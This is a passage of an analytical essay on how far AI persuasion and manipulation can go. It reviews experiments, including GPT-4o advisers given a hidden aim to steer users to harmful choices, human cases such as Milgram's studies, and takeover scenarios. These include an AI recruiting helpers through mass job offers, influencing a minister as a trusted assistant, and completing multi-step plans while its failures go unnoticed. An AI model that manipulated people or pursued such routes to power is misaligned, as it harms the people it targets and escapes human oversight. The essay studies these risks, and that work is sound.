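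Some persuaders could see the target's values and which facts it already had, while the others had to ask. When the target was a bot that always chose what best suited its values, OpenAI's o3 model succeeded 65% of the time with this information and 6% without it. Human persuaders succeeded 22% of the time with it and 29% without it. Without the information, o3 asked the bot fewer questions than people did (4.7 per game, compared with 6.1) but revealed about twice as many facts (5.3, compared with 2.5).

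The researchers then replaced the bot with people, who were given a list of values and a bonus for choosing according to it. Now o3 succeeded 51% of the time without seeing the list, and seeing it made no statistically clear difference. Human persuaders succeeded about a third of the time whether or not they saw the list. Unlike the bot, the people being persuaded may have volunteered information and responded to rhetoric.

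o3 had to ask in only 43 games and saw the target's values in only 35. By the rule of thumb used earlier, a comparison of that size can reliably detect only a difference of about 32 percentage points or more, so the experiment could have missed a useful advantage. In this experiment and a third one on people's real opinions, o3's lead over the human persuaders was statistically clear only when both o3 and the humans could see information about the target.

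People also had trouble following the list of values. In 182 of the 366 completed games, the target's first choice was wrong according to those values before anyone had tried to persuade them, and the researchers excluded these games. A persuader who used a perfect list of the values to predict targets' first choices would have been wrong about half the time.

### Personalised messages

Outside such games, persuaders usually work with facts like a person's age, politics or personality. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of how much such facts help. It personalised conversations in three ways. The first gave the model the person's initial opinion and written reasons for it. The second trained models on conversations with such data attached, and the third used the data to choose the most promising of several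 replies. The last two also used nine demographic and political facts about each person.

On average, personalisation added 0.43 points on the 100-point scale, with a 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.64. No personalisation method added more than 1 point in any experiment. The average conversation moved people by 9.4 points, so nearly all of the effect was possible without personal data.

But the models without the data could still read what people wrote during the conversation and respond to it. The 0.43 points therefore measure how much having data about someone beforehand adds to a conversation with them, not how much knowing something about a person adds over knowing nothing.

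Francesco Salvi and colleagues reported a much larger figure in 2025. In short online debates, GPT-4 received facts about its opponents such as their age, education and political affiliation. People who debated it had 81.2% higher odds of moving towards their opponent's position than people who debated another human. That would raise a 50% chance of moving to about 64%.

Other papers sometimes misread this result. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites it as the gain over a persuader without personal data, and concludes that researchers agree on the "decisive role of personalization". The comparison was with human debaters, as *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reports, so some of the gap may come from GPT-4's own persuasiveness. Without the personal facts, GPT-4's lead over humans was smaller and could have been chance. This suggests that the facts helped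 but doesn't establish by how much.

The best-known evidence for psychological targeting comes from 2017, when Sandra Matz and colleagues published three experiments with Facebook adverts that reached over 3.5 million people. The researchers used people's "likes" to infer how extraverted or open to new experiences those people were, and wrote adverts to match. Matched adverts got up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalised ones.

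But purchases were very rare. In a campaign for a beauty retailer, about 3.1 million people saw the adverts and 390 bought something, or roughly one in 8,000. At that rate, a 50% increase means about five extra purchases per 100,000 people. That may be profitable for the retailer, but it is a tiny change in behaviour. Dean Eckles and colleagues also objected in 2018 that Facebook's software selected which people within each audience saw an advert, so the groups may have differed in more than the advert they received.

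Matz's team returned to the subject in 2024, testing messages that ChatGPT had tailored to people's personalities or political views. According to the summary in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), people found the tailored messages more persuasive than generic ones, and the tailored messages also scored higher on outcomes such as willingness to pay or donate.

People's ratings of a message may not reliably show how much it influences them. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which matching a system's style to the user's personality improved the user's impression of the system but did not make it more persuasive. *Sensed but Not Told* mentions experiments on charitable giving in which a chatbot's emotional style changed trust and empathy without consistently changing donations. Hackenburg's team measured how much people's opinions changed,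 and those opinions are harder to change than ratings of a message.

The choice of comparison matters just as much. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) compared donation appeals tailored to the reader's demographic group with generic appeals and with appeals tailored to the wrong group. The wrongly tailored appeals did worst in both studies, while the correctly tailored ones beat the generic ones in only one. An experiment that compares correctly tailored messages with wrongly tailored ones can therefore find a large gap even if tailoring adds nothing, because the wrongly tailored messages put people off. A sender who could send a generic message instead gains less from tailoring than that gap suggests.

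Age and party may be too crude for effective personalisation. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) notes that most studies tell models to tailor their replies to a person's opinion or demographic background, and cites an argument that effective personalisation needs richer data, such as personality traits or moral values. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but Hackenburg's models also had people's own explanations of their views, which ought to be more useful for changing an opinion than a personality score.

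### How much could targeting add?

Suppose a sender has two messages that work equally well on average. For each person, let $D$ be how much more the first message would move them than the second. Assume that $D$ follows a bell curve around zero with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that the sender's forecasts of $D$ also follow a bell curve and have a correlation $r$ with the truth. If the sender gives each person the message that the forecast favours, the average gain over sending everyone the same message is

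$$\frac{r\,\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.4\,r\,\sigma.$$

Digital twins predicted the answers of the people they were modeled on with an $r$ of about 0.2. With that $r$ and a $\sigma$ of 5 points, the gain is 0.4 points, compared with 2 points for perfect forecasts. If one message works better for most people, targeting adds less, because the sender would have used that message anyway.

Better prediction increases influence in this model. The gain is proportional to the forecast's accuracy, but it is limited by how much people differ in their responses. Hackenburg's gain of 0.43 points could mean that people respond very differently to arguments and the models predicted this badly, or that people respond much alike and there was little to predict. A superintelligent forecaster would gain several times more in the first case and almost nothing extra in the second, and we can't tell which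 case we are in from the average gain alone.

More messages to choose from would also help. If their effects vary independently between people and the forecasts are equally good, picking the best of ten for each person gains about 2.7 times as much as picking the best of two. Language models can write ten messages as easily as two. In Hackenburg's experiments, the method that used personal data to choose between replies had at least a dozen to choose from at each turn, but still added less than a point. The replies all followed the same instructions, though, so they may have been too similar for the choice to matter much.

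Learning who responds to which message requires testing many people. Since nobody can hear both messages for the first time, a sender has to compare groups. If half of the population is extraverted, checking whether a message works 2 points better on extraverts than on everyone else takes about four times as many people as checking whether it adds 2 points overall. By the earlier rule of thumb, that is nearly 77,000 people for one trait and one message. A faster computer doesn't reduce this number, although better data from each person might.

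### Long relationships and private facts

Most of these experiments lasted minutes. *Tailored to you*, from Google DeepMind, followed 992 people who talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. For one group, the chatbot had a summary of a long questionnaire about their personality, life events and habits. For another, it remembered the earlier conversations. A third group's chatbot had neither.

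People noticed the personalisation, but it didn't make them feel closer to the chatbot or more willing to accept its impossible suggestions in a test of overreliance. After the first session, both personalised groups said they were less inclined to follow its advice than the group without personalisation. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that seems to know you too soon may feel intrusive. However, the chatbot with a memory had nothing to remember in the first session, so its instructions to personalise may have caused the difference.

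Memory may matter more as time goes on. People in all three groups disclosed more personal information from one session to the next, but disclosure rose faster with the chatbot that remembered them. The memory group averaged 3.3 disclosures per session, compared with 3.0 for the group without personalisation, a gap that narrowly missed statistical significance. The memory group also accepted slightly more of the chatbot's plausible suggestions in the final test, though this came from an exploratory analysis. Both results need repeating, but they suggest a chatbot could learn private facts by being pleasant to talk to and remembering what it hears, without being better at prediction.

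The chatbot in that study was meant to give good advice, so the study can't show how a manipulative one would use the same information. Scammers who spend weeks asking their victims about work, family and money evidently find the answers useful. The answers help them pick a victim and a story, which is a different task from matching an argument's tone to someone's personality.

Knowing more about a person seems to add little when many people respond to the same argument, when the persuader can see their replies, or when the available facts are only loosely related to the decision. It may add much more when a single fact determines what someone will do. For example, an intruder who learns from a guard's messages that he is expecting a locksmith at six can arrive at six with a toolbox and pose as the locksmith. The intruder needs access to the guard's phone, but very little computation and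 no theory of his personality.

A language model can cheaply search a million people's messages for such opportunities, a job that would once have taken a huge number of clerks. None of these experiments tested a system with that kind of access, or one that spent months steering a particular person towards a particular decision. The adaptive programs in the reward task could follow each person through 100 quick choices, each with an immediate result. Someone deciding whether to hand over a password or leave a job gives a manipulator far fewer chances to learn, so a good model of that person might be more useful than it was in the contest, though it would also be much harder to build.

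## Can cheap influence make people act against their own interests?

A guard who lets in an intruder may lose his job. Most participants in persuasion experiments risk much less, usually changing their mind about a policy or losing a few pence of a bonus. If people are far more careful when they have more to lose, a method that works on half of the participants in an experiment might almost never work on someone in the guard's position.

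### The case that people are hard to fool

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much less gullible than most of us think. In his account, they compare what they hear with what they already believe and check who is telling them. *In The Fake News Era, Are We Too Gullible?*, a leapsmag interview with Mercier, lists some of the checks people make on a speaker: whether the speaker shares their interests, has shown competence and has a reputation for honesty. When a claim is complicated, people also ask whether the argument makes sense. Mercier calls these habits open vigilance. His summary of the book, *Why people are not as gullible as we think*, treats wild rumours and quack medicine as bugs in mechanisms that otherwise work well.

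There is a good evolutionary reason to expect people to have some defences against manipulation. Communication can last only if listeners benefit from it on average. If speakers could regularly exploit listeners, the listeners who ignored them would have done better, and eventually nobody would have listened. But this doesn't show how well those defences work against a new kind of speaker. Our ancestors mostly listened to people whose reputations they knew, whereas a stranger on the telephone can pretend to be calling from a bank.

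Mercier also distinguishes beliefs that guide what people do from beliefs they merely hold. In an article about the book, Harkness (2020) gives the example of people who insist the earth is flat but keep this belief separate from the rest of their lives. An experiment that changes someone's rating of a policy may likewise have changed an opinion they would never act on. Harkness also reports Mercier's conclusion that Nazi propaganda and Hitler's speeches did not win over most people.

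A critical *Book Review* on the site Traditions of Conflict accepts that people are discerning, but doesn't accept that this makes deception rare and unsuccessful. The distinction is reasonable, because someone who sees through 99 lies in 100 is hard to fool but will still believe ten out of a thousand.

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests, especially if the humans worked in teams and had simple automated tools. They could be right even if people are very easy to fool, as long as human con artists already fool them about as well as anyone could. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion by language models, mentions that the models might add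 little because advertisers, campaigners and governments have been refining their techniques for so long.

Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about forecasting events such as elections. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, says both predictions are already false or soon will be. The one about forecasting now looks wrong. *the ai superforecasters are here*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes people whose AI systems have beaten prediction markets by wide margins.

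The prediction about persuasion is harder to judge. AI has since won larger donations than professional canvassers, but someone who gives a few pence to charity isn't clearly acting against their own interests. Kapoor and Narayanan do not seem to have withdrawn the prediction. In May 2026, they continued to argue in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* that governments should make society more resilient to misuse of AI instead of restricting what companies release (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026). A direct test would have AI systems and practised swindlers compete to talk people into costly mistakes, but no ethics committee would allow this with large sums.

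### Obedience in the laboratory

Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the early 1960s come closer to showing people acting against their own interests. Volunteers thought they were helping with a study of memory. Whenever a man in the next room gave a wrong answer, the volunteer had to shock him by pressing the next in a row of 30 switches, labelled from 15 to 450 volts. The man was an actor, and the shocks were fake. At 300 volts he pounded on the wall, and soon after that he fell silent. If the volunteer hesitated, the experimenter used up to four set phrases, which began with "please continue" and ended with telling the volunteer he had no other choice.

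In the first published version of Milgram's experiment, 26 of 40 men continued to 450 volts, and none stopped before 300. They had little to gain by continuing, since Milgram had told them they could keep their $4.50 payment whatever happened. Many were visibly distressed. The experimenter used the same script for everyone and needed no information about any of them.

Later researchers got similar results with milder procedures. Jerry Burger (2009) stopped his replication at 150 volts, where the actor first demands to be let out, and 70% of participants were ready to go on. In Milgram's comparable version, 82.5% continued past that point, and 79% of those went on to the end. In Poland, Dariusz Doliński and colleagues (2017) used only the first ten switches, and 72 of 80 people pressed them all.

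Milgram's archives make his results less striking. The psychologist Gina Perry listened to the recordings and found that the experimenter often went well beyond his four phrases, so the pressure was less simple and less uniform than Milgram had reported. The 65% obedience rate also comes from a single version of the experiment. Nick Haslam, Steve Loughnan and Perry pooled 21 versions in 2014 and found that about 44% of participants had obeyed to the end.

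Some of those who obeyed had also guessed that nobody was getting hurt. Perry concluded that about half of the participants fully believed the shocks were real, and that two-thirds of those disobeyed. This fits Mercier's view that people notice when a situation doesn't make sense. Bare commands also worked badly, and in Burger's replication nobody carried on after hearing the last phrase, which told them they had no choice. But by Perry's figures, about a third of the people who believed they were hurting a stranger went on to the end because a man in a lab coat told them to.

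### A caller who said he was from the police

A crude version of the same method worked outside the laboratory. For at least ten years, starting in 1994, a caller posing as a police officer phoned American restaurants and shops, mostly in small towns. He told managers that an employee had stolen something and that they had to search her themselves. More than 70 such calls are known, across 30 states, and many of the managers strip-searched or otherwise abused the employee.

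In April 2004 he called a McDonald's in Mount Washington, Kentucky, and vaguely described a slightly built young woman with dark hair. The assistant manager decided that the description matched an 18-year-old who was working that day. Like Forer's students, the assistant manager supplied the details that made a general description seem specific. The caller also claimed to have her boss on another line. His demands gradually escalated over three and a half hours. The assistant manager had called in her fiancé to help, and he sexually assaulted the employee on the caller's instructions. The fiancé later went to prison, and the assistant manager lost her job.

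Not everyone obeyed. A cook refused to take part but did nothing to stop it. A maintenance man also refused, which made the assistant manager suspicious enough to call her boss, who had been asleep and had not spoken to any police officer.

Nobody knows how many managers hung up on the caller, so these cases can't show how often the trick worked. It may have failed nearly every time. The caller could try somewhere else. On one night in February 2004, four Wendy's restaurants in a single Massachusetts county received such calls.

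### AI advisers with a hidden aim

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested whether an AI adviser could steer people towards bad choices. Each of their 233 participants dealt with three imaginary problems, either purchases or emotional difficulties such as a quarrel with a friend. For a fitness tracker, for example, they saw a request with a budget and four products: a suitable one, a probable scam, one that was too expensive, and one that looked cheap but required a subscription. Participants rated the options, discussed them with GPT-4o for at least ten turns and rated them again.

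One version of GPT-4o aimed to help the user. A second had a hidden aim to steer the user to a particular harmful option, which earned it 100 points, while the best option earned it none. A third had the same hidden aim and a list of established psychological tactics, such as guilt trips, false urgency and charm. The table shows how often people switched to a harmful option or to the best one.

| Adviser | Purchases: to harmful | Purchases: to best | Emotional: to harmful | Emotional: to best |
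|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 28% | 32% | 13% | 28% |
| Hidden aim | 61% | 5% | 42% | 12% |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 60% | 4% | 42% | 13% |

The abstract gives the rate of harmful purchases with the helpful adviser as 36% instead of 28%, but the gap is large either way. The list of tactics did not change how often people switched to a harmful option, though it may have made the adviser's hidden motive easier to notice. Of the people who discussed purchases with the third version, 29% mentioned signs of a hidden motive without being asked, compared with 13% for the second and nobody for the first.

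Both manipulative versions of GPT-4o had the participant's personality test scores and instructions to reason about their beliefs and feelings. The comparison tests only whether a list of tactics adds anything to that, so the result doesn't mean that GPT-4o needed no psychology.

Participants in the experiment also had few ways to check the advice and little reason to. The products were fictitious and had no brands, so participants couldn't look up reviews, and no one lost money or a friend by choosing badly. Another decision involved buying a weight-loss drug, and many people might have asked someone else before doing that. The study is good evidence that people follow a biased adviser when they have no other source, but it doesn't show how much they would risk on the advice.

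Experiments with more realistic decisions have had mixed results. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions divided an imaginary pension balance among 11 products. They then saw either a cautious or an aggressive recommendation written by AI and could change their choices. About 37% of the difference between the recommendations carried over into people's final portfolios. Adding a short explanation had no detectable effect, which counts somewhat against the idea that people accept advice after weighing the reasons for it. However, neither recommendation was clearly bad, since the resulting portfolios offered about the same return for the risk.

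In the finance part of Akbulut and colleagues' experiments, participants thought they could lose real money. They could keep a small bonus (£1 in Britain) or stake some of it on the investment strategy they had just chosen, which could double or halve their stake. Of those who had read the information cards, 52% staked some of their bonus. After talking to Gemini, 60% did so under the milder instructions and 62% under the manipulative ones. In the health experiments, where people could give up part of a bonus to try a food supplement, Gemini made no clear difference.

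These results don't show people acting against their interests either. Staking the bonus could have been a sensible bet, and the most anyone in Britain stood to lose was 50 pence. Gemini was told to favour one of two funds, not to get people to stake money. The researchers had also invented the investment, so nobody lost anything.

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used a larger sum. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much they would give to a malaria charity if they won. On average they pledged £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to another person and £30.40 without any advice, but these differences could easily be due to chance. People nevertheless rated ChatGPT as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers.

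But ChatGPT had no instructions to change anyone's mind, and in 87% of conversations it endorsed what the person was planning to do. By a rough calculation, the data are also consistent with any effect from a fall of £10 to a rise of £1 compared with no advice. No published experiment seems to have had an AI system try to persuade people to give up a sum of money they would miss. The best evidence that manipulators can do this still comes from fraud victims.

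### The typical person and the most susceptible one

Mercier's view and the evidence from fraud are compatible if people differ greatly in how susceptible they are. Suppose 99% of people would agree to a harmful request one time in 1,000, while the remaining 1% would agree half the time. An experiment on 200 people would produce about one success, and researchers might reasonably conclude that the request doesn't work. A manipulator who reached 100,000 people would have about 600 successes, 500 of them from the susceptible 1%.

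Lei Yu and colleagues (2023) found that a large minority of older Americans were susceptible to a simulated scam. They contacted 644 people, with an average age of about 85, in the name of an invented government agency and claimed there was a problem with their benefits. About 69% never responded, 15% responded but were sceptical, and 16% engaged without showing any doubt. Nobody lost money, and a real fraudster would still have had to get it from the people who engaged.

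Susceptible people are hard to identify in advance. In Sabour's study, people with lower self-esteem switched to harmful purchases somewhat more often, but the researchers tested many traits on small groups, so this could be due to chance. A manipulator doesn't need to identify them in advance, though, and can try everyone and see who responds.

This kind of influence works best when one act is enough, such as handing over a password. A project that takes months needs people who keep cooperating. If someone has to agree $n$ times, and does so with probability $q$ each time, the chance that they never refuse is $q^n$. When $n$ is 30, that chance is 4% for someone who agrees 90% of the time and 74% for someone who agrees 99% of the time. If the project needs five people of the second kind, the chance that none of them ever refuses is about 22%.

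The formula treats each decision as independent, so it underestimates the manipulator's chance of success. In Milgram's experiments, most people who ignored the actor's first demand to be let out went on to the end. After giving 150 volts, they may have found it hard to explain to themselves why 165 was different. An early test can also filter out people who would refuse later, as a scammer's absurd email does.

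The longer a manipulation lasts, the more chances its target has to find out the truth. Milgram's sessions lasted about an hour, in a room where the only authority was the experimenter. In Kentucky, the assistant manager stopped obeying the caller as soon as she talked to her real boss. A manipulator who needs someone's help for months has to keep that person from checking the story with others, or tell a story that holds up when they do. This is much harder than getting someone to click once, though some fraudsters manage it for weeks.

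### What protects people

Developers can train their models to refuse to manipulate. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked models to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models complied with almost no requests on extreme topics. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request, without any tricks to get round its safeguards. The researchers counted attempts to persuade, not successes. One company's refusals also do little good if a manipulator can use another company's model.

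The general warnings and phishing training described earlier typically had effects of only about two points. Warnings about particular frauds may work better. Susanne Scheibe and colleagues (2014) telephoned past victims of fraud and warned them about a scam. Two or four weeks later, a former telemarketer called them with a mock scam. People were less likely to accept the offer outright if they had been warned, whether about the same scam or a different one, but the warning about the same scam lost some of its effect within those weeks.

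People can also learn to distrust a bad adviser if they find out when it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed five science and logic questions with an AI assistant. An assistant that always argued for the wrong answer persuaded them 21% of the time if they learned the correct answer after each conversation, and 48% of the time if they did not. The 48% was higher than the rate for an assistant that was always right (38%).

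This is the largest effect of any protection tested against AI persuasion, but people did no better than guessing on the questions and had nothing to lose. Jones and colleagues found that people tended to trust the assistant from the start and became more cautious only after seeing its mistakes. This is a weakness of the track-record check that Mercier describes. People can't use it until they see the results of the advice, which may take 20 years if the advice is about a pension.

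A delay could remove false urgency and give the target time to ask someone else. Since 2024, British banks have been able to hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours while they investigate. Few experiments have tested how much such delays help. AI persuasion mostly fades within ten months, but we don't know how much of it fades in three days.

The evidence for involving other people is stronger, although it predates AI. In one version of Milgram's experiment, the volunteer worked alongside two actors who refused to go on, and only 4 of 40 volunteers continued to the end. A single dissenter may not be enough to make people stop. When Burger had participants watch one other person refuse, 63% were still ready to continue past 150 volts, which was not clearly lower than the 70% rate among participants who saw nobody refuse.

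Two studies of nurses fit the same pattern. In 1966, the psychiatrist Charles Hofling had an unknown "doctor" telephone 22 nurses and order an excessive dose of an unfamiliar drug, and 21 were about to give it when the researchers stopped them. In a 1977 version by Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson, the nurses knew the drug and could consult colleagues, and only 2 of 18 went along with the order. We can't tell how much of the difference came from being able to consult colleagues and how much from knowing the drug.

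Requiring a second person's approval works best if the two people decide independently. If a trick fools 2% of employees, it fools two who decide independently only one time in 2,500. In Kentucky the caller asked the assistant manager to bring in someone she trusted, and her fiancé believed her when she said that a police officer was on the line. An employer can avoid this by choosing the second person in advance and having them check the story with someone the caller didn't suggest.

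## Which arguments about AI risk rest on manipulation, and how much computation do they need?

A company can have a second person check every visitor's story before the guard opens the door. Whether checks like this would keep an AI system from gaining power depends on what it needs people to do. It might need a hundred strangers to rent servers, millions of voters to change their opinions slightly, or one particular minister to help it. The best-known arguments about AI risk differ on what the system would need from people, and some barely involve manipulation.

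### The role of manipulation

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists manipulating people among six "superpowers" that could help an AI system take control of the world. The others are improving its own intelligence, planning strategy, hacking, inventing technology and making money, according to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter. A system good at manipulation could escape human control, win supporters and get people to further its goals. In Bostrom's scenario, the system pretends to be friendly while it prepares, then acts openly.

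An ability counts as a superpower only if it goes well beyond the combined ability of the rest of civilisation. Nothing in the persuasion experiments comes close to that. A model can be more persuasive than champion debaters and still have less influence than all the world's advertisers, churches and political parties put together. But Bostrom's system doesn't have to start out as a good manipulator, because one that excels at AI research could give itself social skills.

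Holden Karnofsky thinks the danger doesn't depend on superpowers. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, he imagines AI systems about as capable as skilled humans and assumes, for the sake of argument, that they work together to overthrow humanity. Training such a system would take far more computation than running it, so by his estimate the computers that trained the first one could run several hundred million copies, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population, for a year. The copies could earn money and recruit people to rent servers and buy property for them. Because the property would officially belong to humans, the authorities might not notice a problem. The AIs would recruit people by manipulation, deception and threats, but also with honest promises to treat them well after taking over.

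Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, describes a slower loss of control in *What failure looks like* (2019). Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many approaches and see which ones work, or build a good model of Bob and search for something that will sway him. Neither method helps Bob find out whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants, because nobody can measure that quickly. Christiano expects machine learning to make easily measured goals much easier to reach. In his scenario, companies raise their profits by manipulating customers, and police make people feel safe by hiding their own failures. Eventually, human reasoning can't compete with manipulation that keeps improving by trial and error, though there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

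Christiano adds that training may produce AI systems that seek influence. These systems would make themselves useful until society depended so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed at once.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a more dramatic story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A superhuman system escapes from its developer, gathers money and human helpers, and eventually releases an engineered disease. Their main argument, in the chapter "We'd Lose", is that humans can't expect to beat something much smarter than they are. A chess beginner can be sure of losing to a grandmaster without knowing which moves the grandmaster will play. *Resources for Chapter 6*, part of the book's online supplement, discusses why trying to contain such a system or keep up with it would also be risky.

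Many accounts of AI risk also include a system that talks its human overseer into loosening its restrictions.

Karnofsky's argument depends little on manipulation, since the AIs he describes could also pay people, hack computers and make honest deals. Christiano's account of gradual decline depends on manipulation the most. It also requires the least exact prediction, because the manipulators it describes improve by trial and error.

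The complexity argument also leaves out some ways a machine could be superhuman. As Sotala explains, Bostrom distinguishes systems that think faster than humans, those made up of many smaller minds, and those that think better. Intractable problems may well limit how much better a machine can think, but holding twice as many conversations takes only about twice as much computation. The AI that beat the debaters won largely because it was fast, and Karnofsky's AIs would win because there were so many of them.

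### A few helpers out of many people

Karnofsky's AIs need some people to help them, but almost anyone could do tasks like renting a server. Suppose one person in 100,000 would accept a stranger's offer of money to rent a server and ask no questions. A system that sent the offer to ten million people would get about 100 helpers. The personalised phishing emails in the German university test cost roughly 3 cents each. At that price, sending the offers would cost 300,000 dollars, or 3,000 dollars per helper. Some helpers would not need to know that anything was unusual, because setting up a server or collecting a parcel is ordinary paid work.

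Simple methods are enough for this because the system, like a fraudster with a long list of addresses, can write to many people and needs only a few to agree. Better prediction would help it choose people who were likely to agree and unlikely to report it, but a limit on exact prediction would make no difference.

If a system sent ten million strange job offers, any that were reported to the FBI would look like one more scam. The FBI's complaint centre already receives more than 2,000 complaints a day about online crime. The system would be in more danger if an email provider or a bank noticed that thousands of offers had something in common.

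The method also gets much harder when the helpers need unusual access. A hundred willing strangers can rent a lot of servers, but probably none of them works in a high-security laboratory.

### A small shift in a large population

A shift of one percentage point may decide a close election. An AI system could try to produce such a shift by testing messages on random groups and keeping the best one, as campaigns already do. Good forecasts of how groups will react would help, but the system could manage without forecasts for individuals. Dughmi and Xu proved that finding the best possible public message can be intractable, but a campaign only needs a message that works better than its opponent's.

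Other limits matter more, including people's attention, rival messages and forgetting. In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, about 85% of the AI's effect on opinions had disappeared after roughly ten months. If the effect fades at a steady rate, it shrinks by about 17% a month. Suppose a campaign adds one point each month on the 100-point scale, and these effects add up. Its total effect rises to 1.8 points in the second month and 2.5 in the third. It levels off at a little under 6 points, when the campaign loses as much each month as it gains, even though it keeps paying for the same people's attention.

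Christiano's account largely avoids this problem because it doesn't involve a campaign. People already use the products that influence them, and each company improves its own product by its own measure. The security expert Bruce Schneier makes a similar argument in *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021). He expects that, without any science-fiction technology, people will use AI systems to "hack us", and the systems themselves will find and exploit loopholes in social, economic and political rules.

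OpenAI's update that made GPT-4o flatter users, partly through training on their approval, is a small real example of what Christiano describes. OpenAI quickly withdrew it, which also fits his account, since he expects people to notice and fix such problems at first. The episode is not evidence for his more worrying claim that the fixes will eventually stop working because the problems will have become too complex for humans to understand.

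The forum post *Risks from AI persuasion* suggests that people have probably exaggerated the effects of persuasion on social media. It also raises the worry that even if developers succeed in making AI systems do what their users ask, conversations with these systems could distort how people work out what they value. This worry is harder to test, and no experiment has measured such a distortion, which might take decades to develop.

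### One particular person

Sometimes an AI would need to influence a particular person. Karnofsky mentions political leaders and the heads of companies that run large numbers of AIs. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, another forum post, names the leaders of AI companies as the first and most obvious targets. It argues that they are biased towards believing in what they helped to build. It also argues that a company under an AI's influence could spread spyware through the code its models write and try to influence the hundreds of millions of people who use its chatbot. The post makes a good case that these leaders would be valuable targets, but a weaker one that they would be easy to influence, because that claim rests on the writer's impressions of two executives.

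Prediction would help most here. One reader of the post points out that anyone who could simulate a person accurately could try many arguments on the simulation and use the one that worked best. The networks in the reward experiment did this with a crude imitation of people in general, but no existing imitation is nearly good enough to do it for one executive's decision about a company's future. Another reader doubts that manipulation depends mainly on arguments, citing the cult leader Charles Manson, who controlled his followers with drugs and power games.

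The complexity limit rules out certainty about what the executive will do, at least by exact simulation. But missing facts and the small number of attempts are likely to stop a manipulator long before a shortage of computing power does. A single private fact, such as a debt or a secret illness, might help more than a thousandfold increase in computation would.

A manipulator may also be able to influence a person indirectly. Gwern makes a similar point about encryption, where breaking a code can mean solving a mathematical problem that no known method solves quickly. Leaked documents showed that the US National Security Agency often avoids the mathematics. It has intercepted computers in the post to plant hardware in them, tapped cables and stolen keys. The difficulty of the mathematical problem is often one of the least important factors in a system's security. Similarly, a manipulator who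 cannot simulate a minister's mind may still be able to influence the minister through the assistant who chooses which documents the minister reads.

An AI system could be that assistant. A chatbot that a minister consults every morning gets hundreds of attempts a year to influence them and sees the result of each, while a stranger may get only one. It can also leave an option off a list, which may work better than arguing against it. So the people who are hardest for an outsider to influence may be much easier to influence for a system they have chosen to rely on.

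### A plan with many steps

Bostrom's scenario and the one in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* both require a series of steps to succeed. Suppose a plan has ten steps, each succeeds 80% of the time, and a single failure ends the plan. The chance that the plan succeeds is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%. Each step would have to succeed about 93% of the time for the plan to have an even chance.

A system that can see what went wrong and try again does better than this. Suppose it repeats each step until it succeeds or until a failure exposes the plan. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and each failure exposes the plan with probability $x$, the chance of completing $n$ steps is

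$$P = \left(\frac{p}{p + x(1-p)}\right)^{n}.$$

The table gives this chance for ten steps.

| Chance that a failure exposes the plan | Attempts succeed 80% of the time | Attempts succeed 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 11% | about 0% |
| 20% | 61% | about 0% |
| 5% | 88% | 2% |
| 1% | 98% | 42% |
| 0.1% | over 99% | 91% |

A weak method of influence can complete a long plan if failures almost always go unnoticed, but even a strong method will usually fail if any failure ends the plan. The formula therefore implies that people can protect themselves by reporting odd requests, even if they can't make those requests less persuasive. Better prediction helps most when a failure is likely to end the plan, because the system then has few attempts. However, the formula overstates the system's chances, because it assumes that there is always time for another attempt and somebody else to approach,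 which isn't true of a step that depends on one particular person.

In the discussion of Heninger and Johnson's *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, one reader compares re-planning to pinball. A good player can't predict the ball's path far ahead, but tries to keep the ball where the flippers can still reach it. Other readers reply that this requires constant contact with the target. If people's minds are chaotic enough to need repeated nudges, someone who goes on a nature retreat will drift away from what the manipulator intended. People around the target can also react to each nudge and undo it.

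The same arithmetic is a reason to distrust any detailed story about an AI takeover. In *Resources for Part II*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that their scenario "isn't a prediction" and warn readers not to fix on one story, even though each choice in it may seem plausible in isolation. Christiano likewise calls any precise vision of catastrophe highly unlikely. But a general claim can be true even if every detailed version of it is improbable. If 20 independent plans each had an 11% chance of working, the chance that at least one would work would be about 90%. Real plans would not be independent, since discovering one would put people on guard against the rest.

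### Why hasn't a human manipulator done it already?

Manipulation that takes little computation is as old as language. Many ambitious people have been very good at it, some with many helpers, yet nobody has taken over the world. If simple tricks were enough, someone would surely have done so by now. So anyone who expects an AI system to succeed must think it will have something that human manipulators lack, which might turn out to be the detailed understanding of minds that critics say is unattainable.

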